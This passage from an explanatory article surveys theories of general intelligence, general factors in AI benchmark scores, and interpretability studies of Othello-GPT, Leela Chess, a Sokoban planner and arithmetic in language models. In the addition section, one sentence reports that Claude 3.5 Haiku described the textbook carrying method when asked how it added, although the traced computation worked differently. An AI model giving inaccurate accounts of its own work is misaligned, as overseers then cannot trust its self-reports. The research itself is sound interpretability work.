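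Other objections apply only to Thomson's theory. The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected that some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, although a narrow test should use few elements, and that brain damage sometimes affects one ability and leaves the others intact. Willerman and Bailey (1987), in *A note on Thomson's sampling theory for correlations among mental tests*, also thought the theory was probably wrong, because some abilities seem to be anatomically or functionally independent. Van der Maas and colleagues are unsure how robust the findings behind Jensen's and Eysenck's criticisms are. But if two abilities use separate parts of the brain and still correlate, overlapping elements can't fully explain the correlation.

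### Abilities that help each other grow

Mutualism, a theory that van der Maas and others proposed in 2006, doesn't need any overlap. It says that abilities become correlated because they help each other develop. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to reason, for instance, and better reasoning makes it easier to work out what new words mean. The theory borrows its equation from ecology, where it describes species that benefit each other:

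dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the current level of ability i, aᵢ is how fast it grows, and Kᵢ is the level it would reach by itself, which depends on genes and environment. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. Growth stops when each ability reaches its own limit plus the help it gets from the others:

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Suppose a child's vocabulary and reasoning would each reach a limit of 10 alone, and each gets a boost of half the other's level. Both then end up at 20. If the limit for vocabulary were 13 instead, vocabulary would reach 24 and reasoning 22, even though the limit for reasoning had not changed. If the two limits vary independently and equally from child to child, the final abilities will have a correlation of 0.8. A boost of about 0.15 times the other's level is enough to produce the typical correlation of 0.3.

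If all the abilities boost each other equally, mutualism gives exactly the same pattern of correlations as a single factor with equal loadings, so it is another way to get a general factor without a general ability. Unlike in Thomson's model, the abilities affect each other, so helping a young child with one should eventually help with others. Van der Maas and colleagues stress that these effects can be weak and limited to a few pairs of abilities, since practice at one task often does little for others.

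The psychologist Gilles Gignac objected that the general factor, g, is stable from about the age of three, whereas mutualism seems to predict that it grows stronger through childhood. Van der Maas and Kan dispute his main premise. Newer evidence suggests that comparing children at a given age may be a poor way to study how each child develops. In *Beyond Structure and Change*, Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues (2026) tested one group of children in three successive years, starting when they were about 6 to 11. The pattern of correlations between tests was very stable, but the children who improved across the tests in the first year were not the same ones who did so in the second. Across the paper's four studies, g at any one time was only very weakly related to how children changed. This is evidence against the idea that g drives a child's development. It also means that mutualism needs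 to be tested on growth within individual children.

### A few widely used processes

Process overlap theory, by Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway, is a more specific successor to Thomson's model. Kovacs and Conway propose that each test question requires several mental processes, but no single process is required for every question. Some processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions, help with a wide variety of questions. Others help only with certain kinds of questions, such as verbal or spatial ones. The general factor appears because many tests draw on the same widely used processes.

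The theory also differs from Thomson's in how the processes combine. Within one domain, such as spatial thinking, a strong process can make up for a weak one. Between domains it can't, so you have to succeed in every domain that a question involves:

P(correct) = Πₗ e^(Sₗ) / (1 + e^(Sₗ))

Here Sₗ adds up how far your processes in domain l exceed the question's difficulty, and Π means you multiply the results for all the domains. Suppose a puzzle needs both spatial thinking and attention. If S is 2 for spatial thinking and 0 for attention, your chances in the two domains are 88% and 50%, so you solve the puzzle 44% of the time. Raising your spatial S to 4 only increases this to 49%, because attention still limits you to 50%.

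This puts process overlap theory between the two views. It proposes a fairly small group of processes with wide scope instead of a single general ability. Its weakness is that Conway and colleagues don't yet say exactly what these processes are or how they are related. They leave this open on purpose because researchers disagree about how to divide up and measure attention.

### The evidence for a real general ability

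Defenders of g have evidence besides the correlations between tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, cites a finding that general factors from independently designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95. This would be surprising if g were an accident of which tests psychologists chose. But Thomson's model also predicts it, because any two large and varied sets of tests would sample the same pool, so their general factors would estimate the same total.

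The genetic evidence is harder for Thomson to explain. A genetic correlation measures how far the same genetic differences affect two traits. *Intelligence indexes generalist genes for cognitive abilities* reports that genetic correlations between abilities are consistently above 0.50, compared with about 0.30 for correlations between the test scores themselves. *Transcriptome-wide and stratified genomic structural equation modeling identify neurobiological pathways* reports 76 genes whose estimated activity affects all seven mental abilities it covers, and another 62 that affect particular abilities separately from g.

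This is good evidence that some causes of intelligence are general, but it doesn't show that thinking itself uses a general mechanism. A gene that helps nerve cells develop could improve thousands of separate mechanisms. Thomson's elements would then no longer be independent, but there could still be a great many of them, each with its own function.

### General factors in AI models

Researchers can do the same analysis on AI models by treating each model as a person and each benchmark, or standard set of test problems, as a mental test. The correlations are much higher than for people. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, found a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones.

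Most studies find one large factor. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, reports that a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance in scores on 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Krakauer found 90%, but with only 19 models and five benchmarks.

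The number of factors depends on which models and tests you include. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors in 29 models, for comprehension, reasoning and predicting text. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), the main dimension explained only about half the variance, and a much smaller second one was barely distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on the second dimension were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI calls the dimension "Claudiness".

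In Krakauer's analysis of four benchmarks, the general factor explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models released from September 2024 onwards, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. This might mean models are becoming more specialised, but the two groups contained just eight and four models, and Krakauer treats the result as provisional. Recent models also scored near the top of some of these benchmarks, which leaves few differences between them to correlate.

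Epoch AI combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which places models' capabilities and benchmarks' difficulties on one scale. The index therefore assumes a single dimension, although it predicts the actual scores well. It works less well when people are included, because some benchmarks are easy for people and hard for models. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore tries four dimensions of skill.

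### Could training scale explain it?

Language models differ enormously in their number of parameters, amount of training text and computing power used in training, and a model with more of all three tends to be better at almost everything. Suppose scores on a law benchmark and a chemistry benchmark each have a correlation of 0.9 with the scale of training, and have nothing else in common. By Spearman's reasoning, with scale in place of g, their correlation with each other will be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

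A general factor can appear even if no part of a model helps with more than one subject. Suppose ten subjects each have 1,000 rules of their own, and a small model learns 400 of the rules for each subject, a medium one 600, and a large one 800. If scores depend only on how many rules a model knows, the correlation between any two subjects will be 1, and one factor will explain all the variance. Thomson's explanation required tests to share elements, but here the scores correlate because larger models learn more rules in every subject. The general factor measures how much the models learned, not whether they learned many rules or a few principles.

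Some evidence suggests that scale matters in this way. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that the comprehension factor in the 29-model sample correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the number of parameters explained only 25% of the variation in the general factor. But parameter count is an incomplete measure of scale, since two models of the same size can learn from very different amounts of text. Release dates have a similar effect. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations between benchmarks.

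Developers' choices could also produce a general factor. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, but developers improve them all at the same time because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch AI considers Claudiness a small piece of evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. That was true of the models in the 2025 data, but Anthropic's later models have produced major mathematical proofs, and we can't tell from the scores alone whether this came from general improvement or from separate work on mathematics.

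Researchers could learn more by testing models on something unusual that no developer had trained them to do, and checking whether their general scores predict the results. Epoch AI suggests this but points out that nobody outside the companies knows what the models saw in training, so it is hard to tell what counts as unusual. The prediction would also have to hold among models of similar scale and age, since larger and newer models might otherwise do better just by having learned more of everything.

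## What rules does a network trained on a board game use?

A high benchmark score could come from a few general abilities or from a huge number of separate rules, so researchers have also looked inside networks to see what they learn. Board games are useful for this because their rules are exact, and anyone can check whether a network's answer is right.

Two people play Othello on an 8 × 8 board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with discs on the four central squares. On your turn, you place a disc so that a straight line of your opponent's discs lies between it and another of your discs. You then flip the trapped discs to your colour. One move can trap discs in several directions. The player with more discs at the end wins.

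In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from Othello games in which both players chose legal moves at random. It is built like a language model, with eight layers and 25 million parameters, but its only "words" are the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. Its task was to predict the next move, and nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that it still predicted a legal move in 99.94% of 58,992 positions.

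### Is there a board inside the network?

Li and colleagues used probes to look for the board in the network's activity. A linear probe for "black", "white" or "empty" got 20.4% of squares wrong, while a probe that was itself a small neural network got only 1.7% wrong. But a powerful probe might compute the board itself instead of finding it already represented in the activity, so they edited Othello-GPT's activity until the probe's output was a different board. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, even if no real game could have reached it.

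*Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (Nanda) explains why the linear probe failed. The network predicts moves for both players and represents a disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to whoever moves next, so the code for a black disc reverses after every move. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" that reached 99% accuracy by the middle of the network. They could also change a disc's owner by adding the probe's direction to the network's activity. Judged against the edited board, the network's predictions then averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit.

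A probe could do fairly well using only who had played on each square, without accounting for flips. *How High Is 0.6?* therefore compared the probes with summaries of the game that never flip a disc. It found the strongest evidence that the network represents a board when the discs were labeled "mine" and "yours".

So Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation. But it still has to compute the board from the list of moves, and the legal moves from the board, and it could do either with a short procedure or with many rules.

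### A rule that sometimes misfires

Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager investigated both steps in 2024. Identifying empty squares turned out to be simple, because a square is empty until somebody plays there and stays filled afterwards. Attention heads in the first layer pass on which squares players have used. Nanda and colleagues found that, at that point, a probe can tell empty squares from filled ones with 98.9% accuracy.

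Working out who owns a disc is harder. Jennifer Lin's team found a neuron near the start of the network that applies this rule:

If A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs".

The last move was the opponent's, and a disc on A4 often traps discs on the squares next to it. There is no need to check D4 because it is one of the four squares occupied from the start.

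But suppose your opponent plays A4 to trap your disc on B5, using their disc on C6. You also have discs on B4, C4, D4 and E4, which stay yours because F4 is empty. The rule's conditions still hold, so the neuron wrongly pushes three of your discs towards "theirs". In cases like this, the network takes longer to settle on the right owner, but other rules in later layers correct the mistake.

The researchers saw the same thing in many positions, with the network's estimate of who owned a square going up and down from layer to layer before settling. You would expect this if the network adds up many rules that are usually but not always right, like the cues in the café example. Some neurons seem to ignore the discs and respond to the move number, which is useful because corner moves are never legal in the first few turns but often are later.

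### The patterns that make a move legal

Once the network has represented the board, it has to find the legal moves. A move to an empty square is legal if a straight line of one or more opposing discs starts next to that square and ends at one of the player's own discs. From a corner, such a line can run in three directions and contain one to six opposing discs, which gives 18 patterns. The whole board has 1,036 patterns.

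Jennifer Lin's team checked whether single neurons detect these patterns. They scored each neuron with F1, which is high only if the neuron is active when one of its patterns is present and inactive otherwise. In layers 4 to 6, counting from 0, neurons that each served a single move matched 75.2% of the patterns with an F1 above 0.99. With a threshold of 0.9 and no limit on how many moves a neuron served, the share rose to 90.6%.

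The team then switched off the pattern neurons. In layers 3 to 6, the probability of the move that a neuron supported fell by an average of 1.5%, while the probability of other squares rose by 0.03%. In the last layer, the supported move's probability instead rose by an average of 15%. The neurons there lower the probability of legal moves, perhaps because the training games were random and the network has to give all legal moves the same probability.

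The small effect in the middle layers is consistent with many parts supporting the same answer, and it means that no single neuron explains much of the network's choice. The team's best guess was that Othello-GPT is a bag of heuristics, although they couldn't rule out that it also contains a short general algorithm. A bag of heuristics would explain why the network occasionally predicts an illegal move, a mistake that a short program written from the rules would not make.

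### Turning neurons into decision trees

Finding such rules by hand is slow. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree uses the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions, such as whether your opponent has a disc on D1, to predict how active the neuron will be. In layer 5, trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves well when the researchers replaced neurons like these with the trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons instead.

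They also tested whether the neurons do what their trees describe. For each square, they picked two different patterns that make a move there legal, and switched off the neurons for only one of them. If the trees are right, this should hurt the move when it is legal because of that pattern, but not when it is legal because of the other one. The last two columns show how often the move's probability fell below 1% or 10% of its original value:

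| Squares tested | Why the move was legal | Below 1% | Below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 | Pattern whose neurons were off | 5.8% | 28.7% |
| All 60 | Other pattern | 1.5% | 9.4% |
| 48 away from the centre | Pattern whose neurons were off | 7.7% | 34.4% |
| 48 away from the centre | Other pattern | 0.76% | 7.9% |

Away from the centre of the board, the most severe drops in a move's probability were about ten times as common for the pattern whose neurons were turned off. This is good evidence that the rules are real. But even there, with those neurons off, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability about two-thirds of the time, so other parts of the network must also support it.

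The count of 913 could be too low, because four questions can't capture a rule with five conditions. We also learn little from it about how the network tracks the discs, because the trees are given who owns each square and which discs have just flipped, which is most of what the network had to work out from the list of moves.

### Circuits that don't fit the rules

The network doesn't seem to track discs by local rules alone. In a 2025 study, Jim Maar found global circuits that carry changes of disc ownership from move to move. Singh and colleagues, who cite the study, describe these circuits as explicitly not rule-based, so their trees can't capture them.

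Nanda and colleagues had already found that the network represents which discs each move flips. When they removed this signal for one disc, the network tended to predict moves as if that disc had not been flipped. Its errors, judged against the board without that flip, fell from 1.69 to 0.49 per position.

A network could use a record of flips to work out who owns each disc. A disc belongs to the player who placed it if it has flipped an even number of times, and to the opponent otherwise. This method works for every square at every point in the game, so a circuit that used it would have much wider scope than the rule about A4. The network might still need many local rules to detect the flips.

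The network also has more than one way to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. Near the end, most empty squares are legal moves, so simpler cues may be enough. Yet editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its predictions in these late positions, so the network uses both methods.

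### Could eight layers do it any other way?

Othello-GPT has only eight layers, too few to track the board in the obvious way, by starting from the opening position and updating it after each move. A full game takes up to 60 updates, each depending on the result of the last, and Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need 60 layers to work like this.

The network also cannot look up the board it worked out one move ago, because that board is complete only in a middle layer, and a layer can use only what earlier layers produced for previous moves. By the time the old board is available, the new one should already be finished. The network therefore has to work on all the moves at once, using partial information. A natural way to do this is to apply rules that are probably right, then others that correct them. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*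 (2025) likewise describes several layers gradually building the board while also using it.

Any method of finding legal moves in Othello requires local checks. An ordinary program would go through the squares one by one and test the lines leading from each, while a transformer can run all these tests in parallel. To someone inspecting the network, the tests would look like a thousand unrelated rules, even though all 1,036 patterns follow from one sentence in the rules of Othello.

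This objection greatly weakens Othello-GPT as evidence that networks tend to learn heuristics rather than procedures. Parallel local checks may be close to the best design that eight layers allow. The network is also large for such a simple game, so it has room for thousands of special cases that a smaller network might have to replace with something more general. But the objection explains why the rules run in parallel better than it explains why some are wrong. The patterns for legal moves are exact, while the rule about A4 is only a heuristic, and it isn't clear whether any exact method of tracking the discs would fit in eight layers.

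### Does a chess network look ahead?

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network, is a better test of whether networks can learn a procedure. Its network receives the current position directly, so it can use all 15 of its layers to choose a move. Leela normally combines this network with a separate program that searches possible continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested the network without the search program, and it still had a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

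The researchers wanted positions that simple rules couldn't solve, so they kept only the puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version of it didn't, about 22,500 out of 900,000. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook checkmates on h4. If Leela looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4, where the rook will land.

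The researchers tested this with activation patching. They altered each position slightly, in a way that changed Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied activity from the altered position into the original run, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land cut the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, cut the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50% to 37%.

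They also found an attention head that carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. This head has 4,096 attention weights for each position. Zeroing only the weight that links these two squares cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a far larger effect than zeroing all the others. A simple probe could read the third move's destination from Leela's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% from a network with random weights.

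Together these results are strong evidence of look-ahead, at least in difficult positions. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they followed only one line of play in each puzzle. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to longer and branching lines. Cruz found weak traces of the seventh move. In puzzles with two equally good first moves, disrupting a later move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other first move, so it appears to compare alternatives.

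Cruz also found that the mechanisms depend on the type of position. The head that Jenner and colleagues identified does similar work for the third, fifth and seventh moves, but it matters most when the opponent captures on the square where a piece has just landed, and when the line ends in checkmate. Another head is more active in lines without checkmate. Cruz couldn't determine whether these mechanisms amount to true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

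### What is chess look-ahead made of?

Some of Leela's parts are simple. Jenner and colleagues found 22 attention heads that follow the moves of a knight, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. A rook head can link a rook to the squares it attacks now, and it can do the same from a square that a rook will reach two moves later. When the researchers blocked information from leaving the third move's square through the heads for the type of piece making that move, the log odds of the right first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Leela therefore seems to apply the same rules about how pieces move to present and future positions.

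*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) broke a newer version of Leela into small features and checked many of them against written rules. One feature is active on squares that an opposing rook defends along its row. In one position, White could checkmate immediately by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but Leela gave this move a probability of only 28.8%. When the researchers copied the rook feature onto h7, as if a rook defended the pawn, the probability fell to 9.3%.

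A feature that detects White's own pawn on g2 was lowering the probability of checkmate, although that pawn has nothing to do with the checkmate. Switching off the feature raised the probability to 90.6%. A player who simply checked whether the queen move ended the game would ignore that pawn. The team also compared the 100 most influential features behind each of Leela's top two moves in each position. On average, the two sets shared only 7% of their combined features, so Leela evaluates different moves largely in parallel and with different features.

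Other rules can also override look-ahead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, Leela ranked the right move first at a middle or late layer but not in its final answer. The signs of look-ahead were still there, but the last layers favour safe play, and in 68% of these puzzles Leela replaced the winning move, usually part of a sacrifice, with a quiet one.

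To test this explanation, the researchers adjusted Leela's activity in layer 13 so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the modified network solved 519 more but failed 129 that Leela had solved before. A preference for safety is a sensible rule in ordinary games but tends to fail in puzzles. So even when Leela has something like a procedure for looking ahead, the result is only one of several influences on its move.

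### Can local rules add up to a plan?

The clearest answer comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which you push boxes onto targets. You can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of what each move does. They used probes to read the route the network planned for each box. The plans grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and changing a plan inside the network changed its moves.

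Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found out how a network of the same type builds these plans. It keeps several maps of the warehouse, each for a direction such as "push right". High activity on a square means that a box on that square will go that way. A few kinds of small rule then change the maps:

1. Starting rules mark squares beside the boxes and targets.
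2. Extension rules continue each path by a square or so, usually straight ahead, but sometimes around a corner.
3. Walls and other obstacles add negative activity. The extension rules carry this back along the path and erase it, which leaves room for another route.
4. If two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

For example, suppose a box is four squares to the left of a target, with nothing in between. One path grows to the right from the box and another grows to the left from the target, until they meet. If a wall is in the way, the path fades and one that turns a corner can replace it. No single rule contains the route, and each rule uses information only from within a few squares.

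The researchers confirmed that the maps hold the plan. When they erased what 59 of these maps had stored from earlier steps, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the network's other 37 maps reduced that share by only 10.5%. They found the same kinds of rule in four more networks they trained separately.

This is good evidence that planning can consist of local rules, as Sodium claimed in defending the bag of heuristics. But these rules are very different from a rule that applies only to one square, such as A4. There are only a few kinds, the network applies them repeatedly to every square, and a short description covers most of what they do.

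Much of this comes from the network's design. It uses the same small grids of weights on every part of the board, so it couldn't have learned a separate rule for each square as Othello-GPT did. It also runs its three layers three times before each action and carries the results over to the next action, so it can extend a plan step by step rather than all in one pass. Its rules can also work on much larger boards. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 puzzles, but it solved a 40 × 40 puzzle after Taufeeque and colleagues made its extension rules 1.4 times as strong.

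## Does a language model add numbers by many rules or by one procedure?

The Sokoban network's designers built it to apply the same rules to every square, but nothing in a language model's design forces it to treat all numbers alike. It could learn a general method of adding, memorise the answers to thousands of separate sums, or do something in between. Addition is a good test case because the general method is short and well known. Schoolchildren add the digits in each column from right to left and carry whenever a column reaches 10, which works for numbers of any length.

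Researchers mostly study one-step arithmetic, in which the model has to give the answer straight after the equals sign, without writing out any working.

### Finding the neurons that do arithmetic

Nikankin and colleagues looked for the arithmetic circuit in four language models and concentrated on Llama3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. Llama3-8B treats each whole number up to about 1,000 as a single token, so "226 − 68 =" is four tokens. Unlike a child working on paper, the model doesn't receive the digits of 226 separately.

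The researchers found the circuit by activation patching. They ran the model on "226 − 68 =" and replaced the output of one attention head or MLP layer at a time with its output from another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If this made 158 less likely or 38 more likely, that part was important.

The circuit starts in the first MLP layer, which picks out properties of each number, such as whether it is greater than 100. A few attention heads then copy the two numbers and the operation to the position of the equals sign, where MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. When the researchers replaced each outside component's activity with its average, the circuit still accounted for 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the right answer.

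Most neurons in those later layers were unnecessary too. For each operation, 200 neurons per layer were enough, or 3,200 across 16 layers. That is about 1.5% of the neurons in those layers.

The team then plotted how active each of these neurons was for every pair of numbers up to 300. Many have a clear pattern. Some respond when one of the numbers, or the answer, falls in a certain range, and others respond to a particular remainder or to particular digits. One subtraction neuron responds when the two numbers are equal and raises the score of 0. The team compared every neuron with a list of such rules and classed 91% of the neurons as heuristics.

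That percentage is less impressive than it sounds, because the problems that most activated a neuron only had to include 60% of those a rule predicted for the neuron to count as a match. The researchers also wrote the list of rules after looking at the neurons.

Ablation, which means switching off parts of the model, gives better evidence. When the team switched off all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the problems covered by that rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and it fell less on other problems. The model still got most of the affected problems right, partly because other rules supported the same answers. In Pythia-6.9B, an older model, switching off 25 neurons per layer, drawn from several of the rules that applied to each problem, brought accuracy close to zero. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen important neurons reduced accuracy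 much less.

Nikankin and colleagues also describe roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation as unique to it. This figure appears to come from comparing pairs of operations, where on average 54% of the neurons important for at least one operation were important for both. Since each operation has 3,200 important neurons, two operations would share about 2,200 of them, or 70%. Operations such as addition and subtraction may therefore share more neurons than the 45% figure suggests.

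### Working out 226 − 68

One neuron that the team found is very active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Suppose a second rule supports answers that end in 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 satisfy both rules, so the model needs at least one more to separate them. A rule for answers with 5 as the middle digit would do it. If each rule adds one point, the scores are:

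| Rule | Status | 153 | 158 | 168 | 178 | 258 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is between 150 and 180 | observed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer ends in 8 | illustrative | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Middle digit of answer is 5 | illustrative | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The two illustrative rules resemble real ones. The team lists a subtraction neuron that responds to an 8 in the second number, and an addition neuron for answers whose middle digit is 6.

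Another rule that applies to 226 − 68 is that the first number is even. Neurons that depend on only one number often don't favour particular answers. They seem to provide information for later layers, which could combine "the first number is even" with "the second number is even" to favour even answers.

Real neurons contribute unequal amounts, and some don't activate when they should. The problems the model got wrong had more applicable neurons on average than the ones it got right, but slightly less total support for the right answer. Its errors therefore seem to come mainly from rules being too weak rather than too few.

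The neuron for answers between 150 and 180 can respond correctly only if the answer has been at least roughly computed. Either the neuron does part of the subtraction itself, for example by giving the first number a positive weight and the second a negative one, or earlier parts of the model have already done it. We can't tell which from a list of rules, so we also need to know how the model represents numbers.

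### Adding by turning circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that language models have a single procedure for adding. They studied three models, including Llama3.1-8B, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In these models, a number n has a position on a line and on four circles:

[n, cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

T is the number of steps in one trip round a circle. On the circle with ten steps, 7, 17 and 27 share a position, so the position gives the last digit. The circle with two steps separates odd from even numbers, and the one with a hundred steps gives a rough idea of size. Researchers call positions on such circles Fourier features. Together, the line and the circles form a kind of helix, like a spiral staircase on which numbers ten apart are directly above one another.

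To add two numbers on a circle, you turn by the first and then by the second. Each step on the ten-step circle is 36°, so 7 is at 252° and 5 is at 180°. Together they make 432°, a full turn plus 72°, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 7 + 5. On the hundred-step circle, the same two numbers make 25.2° + 18° = 43.2°, the position of 12. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from research on small networks trained only on addition that wraps around, as hours do.

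The Clock would be a universal procedure for addition, since it works the same way for every pair of numbers. To test whether the helix matters, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a model's activity for the first number with the position their formula gave it. In GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, this raised the score of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activity. They also found a helix for the sum at the equals sign. Five of GPT-J's middle MLP layers seem to build it from the helices for the two numbers, and later layers turn it into an answer.

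They didn't find the turning itself. They suspect that the model uses an identity from trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

But Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate this calculation in the network. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. They accept that the Clock may be one of several methods a model uses at once.

A circle in a network's activity is weak evidence that the network uses it to add, unless changing the circle also changes the answers, as it did for Kantamneni and Tegmark. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers in every language-trained system they examined. Even the frequencies of numbers in ordinary text have these patterns, presumably because people like round numbers. An LSTM, an older kind of network, had a stronger ten-step pattern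 than a transformer trained on the same text. Yet a linear probe recovered last digits from the LSTM no better than chance, while it scored 85 with the transformer on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths through the network. One estimates that the answer is near 92. The other works on the last digits, with a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" that supports answers ending in 5. The model combines the two to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it instead described the textbook method of carrying the 1.

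The last-digit path works like a lookup table, so it is a set of rules. But 100 entries are enough to find the last digit of any sum, and the same feature was also active in very different text, such as a passage where the model worked out the year a journal volume appeared.

### Six months after August

The clearest evidence that language models reuse an addition procedure comes from questions that don't look like sums. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then turns 14 into February. Earlier research had found that the model represents the months as a circle, with December next to January, but it doesn't answer by moving six steps round that circle from August.

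The researchers established this by patching in both directions. They first found that, about halfway through the network, a part of the model's activity, at most 16 dimensions out of 4,096, carries the result of a calculation. When they copied this part from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", whatever the question was. It did so about as often as it normally answers such questions correctly.

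Copying in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, made the model answer 14. The model gave the expected total in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114, and it never answered with a month. The results also differed between totals of 3 and 15, which both mean March and would be at the same point on a twelve-step circle.

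The model does much of the computation in one MLP layer, layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons (0.2% of the layer) that are important for addition. It uses 16 of them for questions about months, 15 for weekdays and nearly all for hours. The table gives the model's accuracy with the whole layer on, with the 28 neurons off, and with only those 28 in the layer on. The questions about time cover up to 12 months, 7 days or 24 hours ahead.

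| Task | Whole layer on | The 28 off | Only the 28 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of numbers up to 100 | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% |

The neurons fall into groups whose activity repeats every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. For "four hours after 18:00", the groups for 2, 5, 10 and 20 all give the right remainder for 22. But 2, 42 and other numbers have the same remainders, and the groups for 50 and 100 hardly respond to this question, so other parts of the model must help select 22. Switching off only the two neurons that track whether a total is odd or even made the model give more probability to neighbouring answers, such as the month before or after the right one.

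The model is much worse at turning the total back into a month. It answered every question correctly when the total was 12 or less, but only 55% when it had to go past December. For example, "twenty months after October" should give a total of 30 and the answer June. The model gets such questions wrong, but when Feucht and colleagues copied its activity into an addition problem, the right total came out in 63% of cases. In those cases, it had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month. We still don't know how it converts 14 into February when it succeeds.

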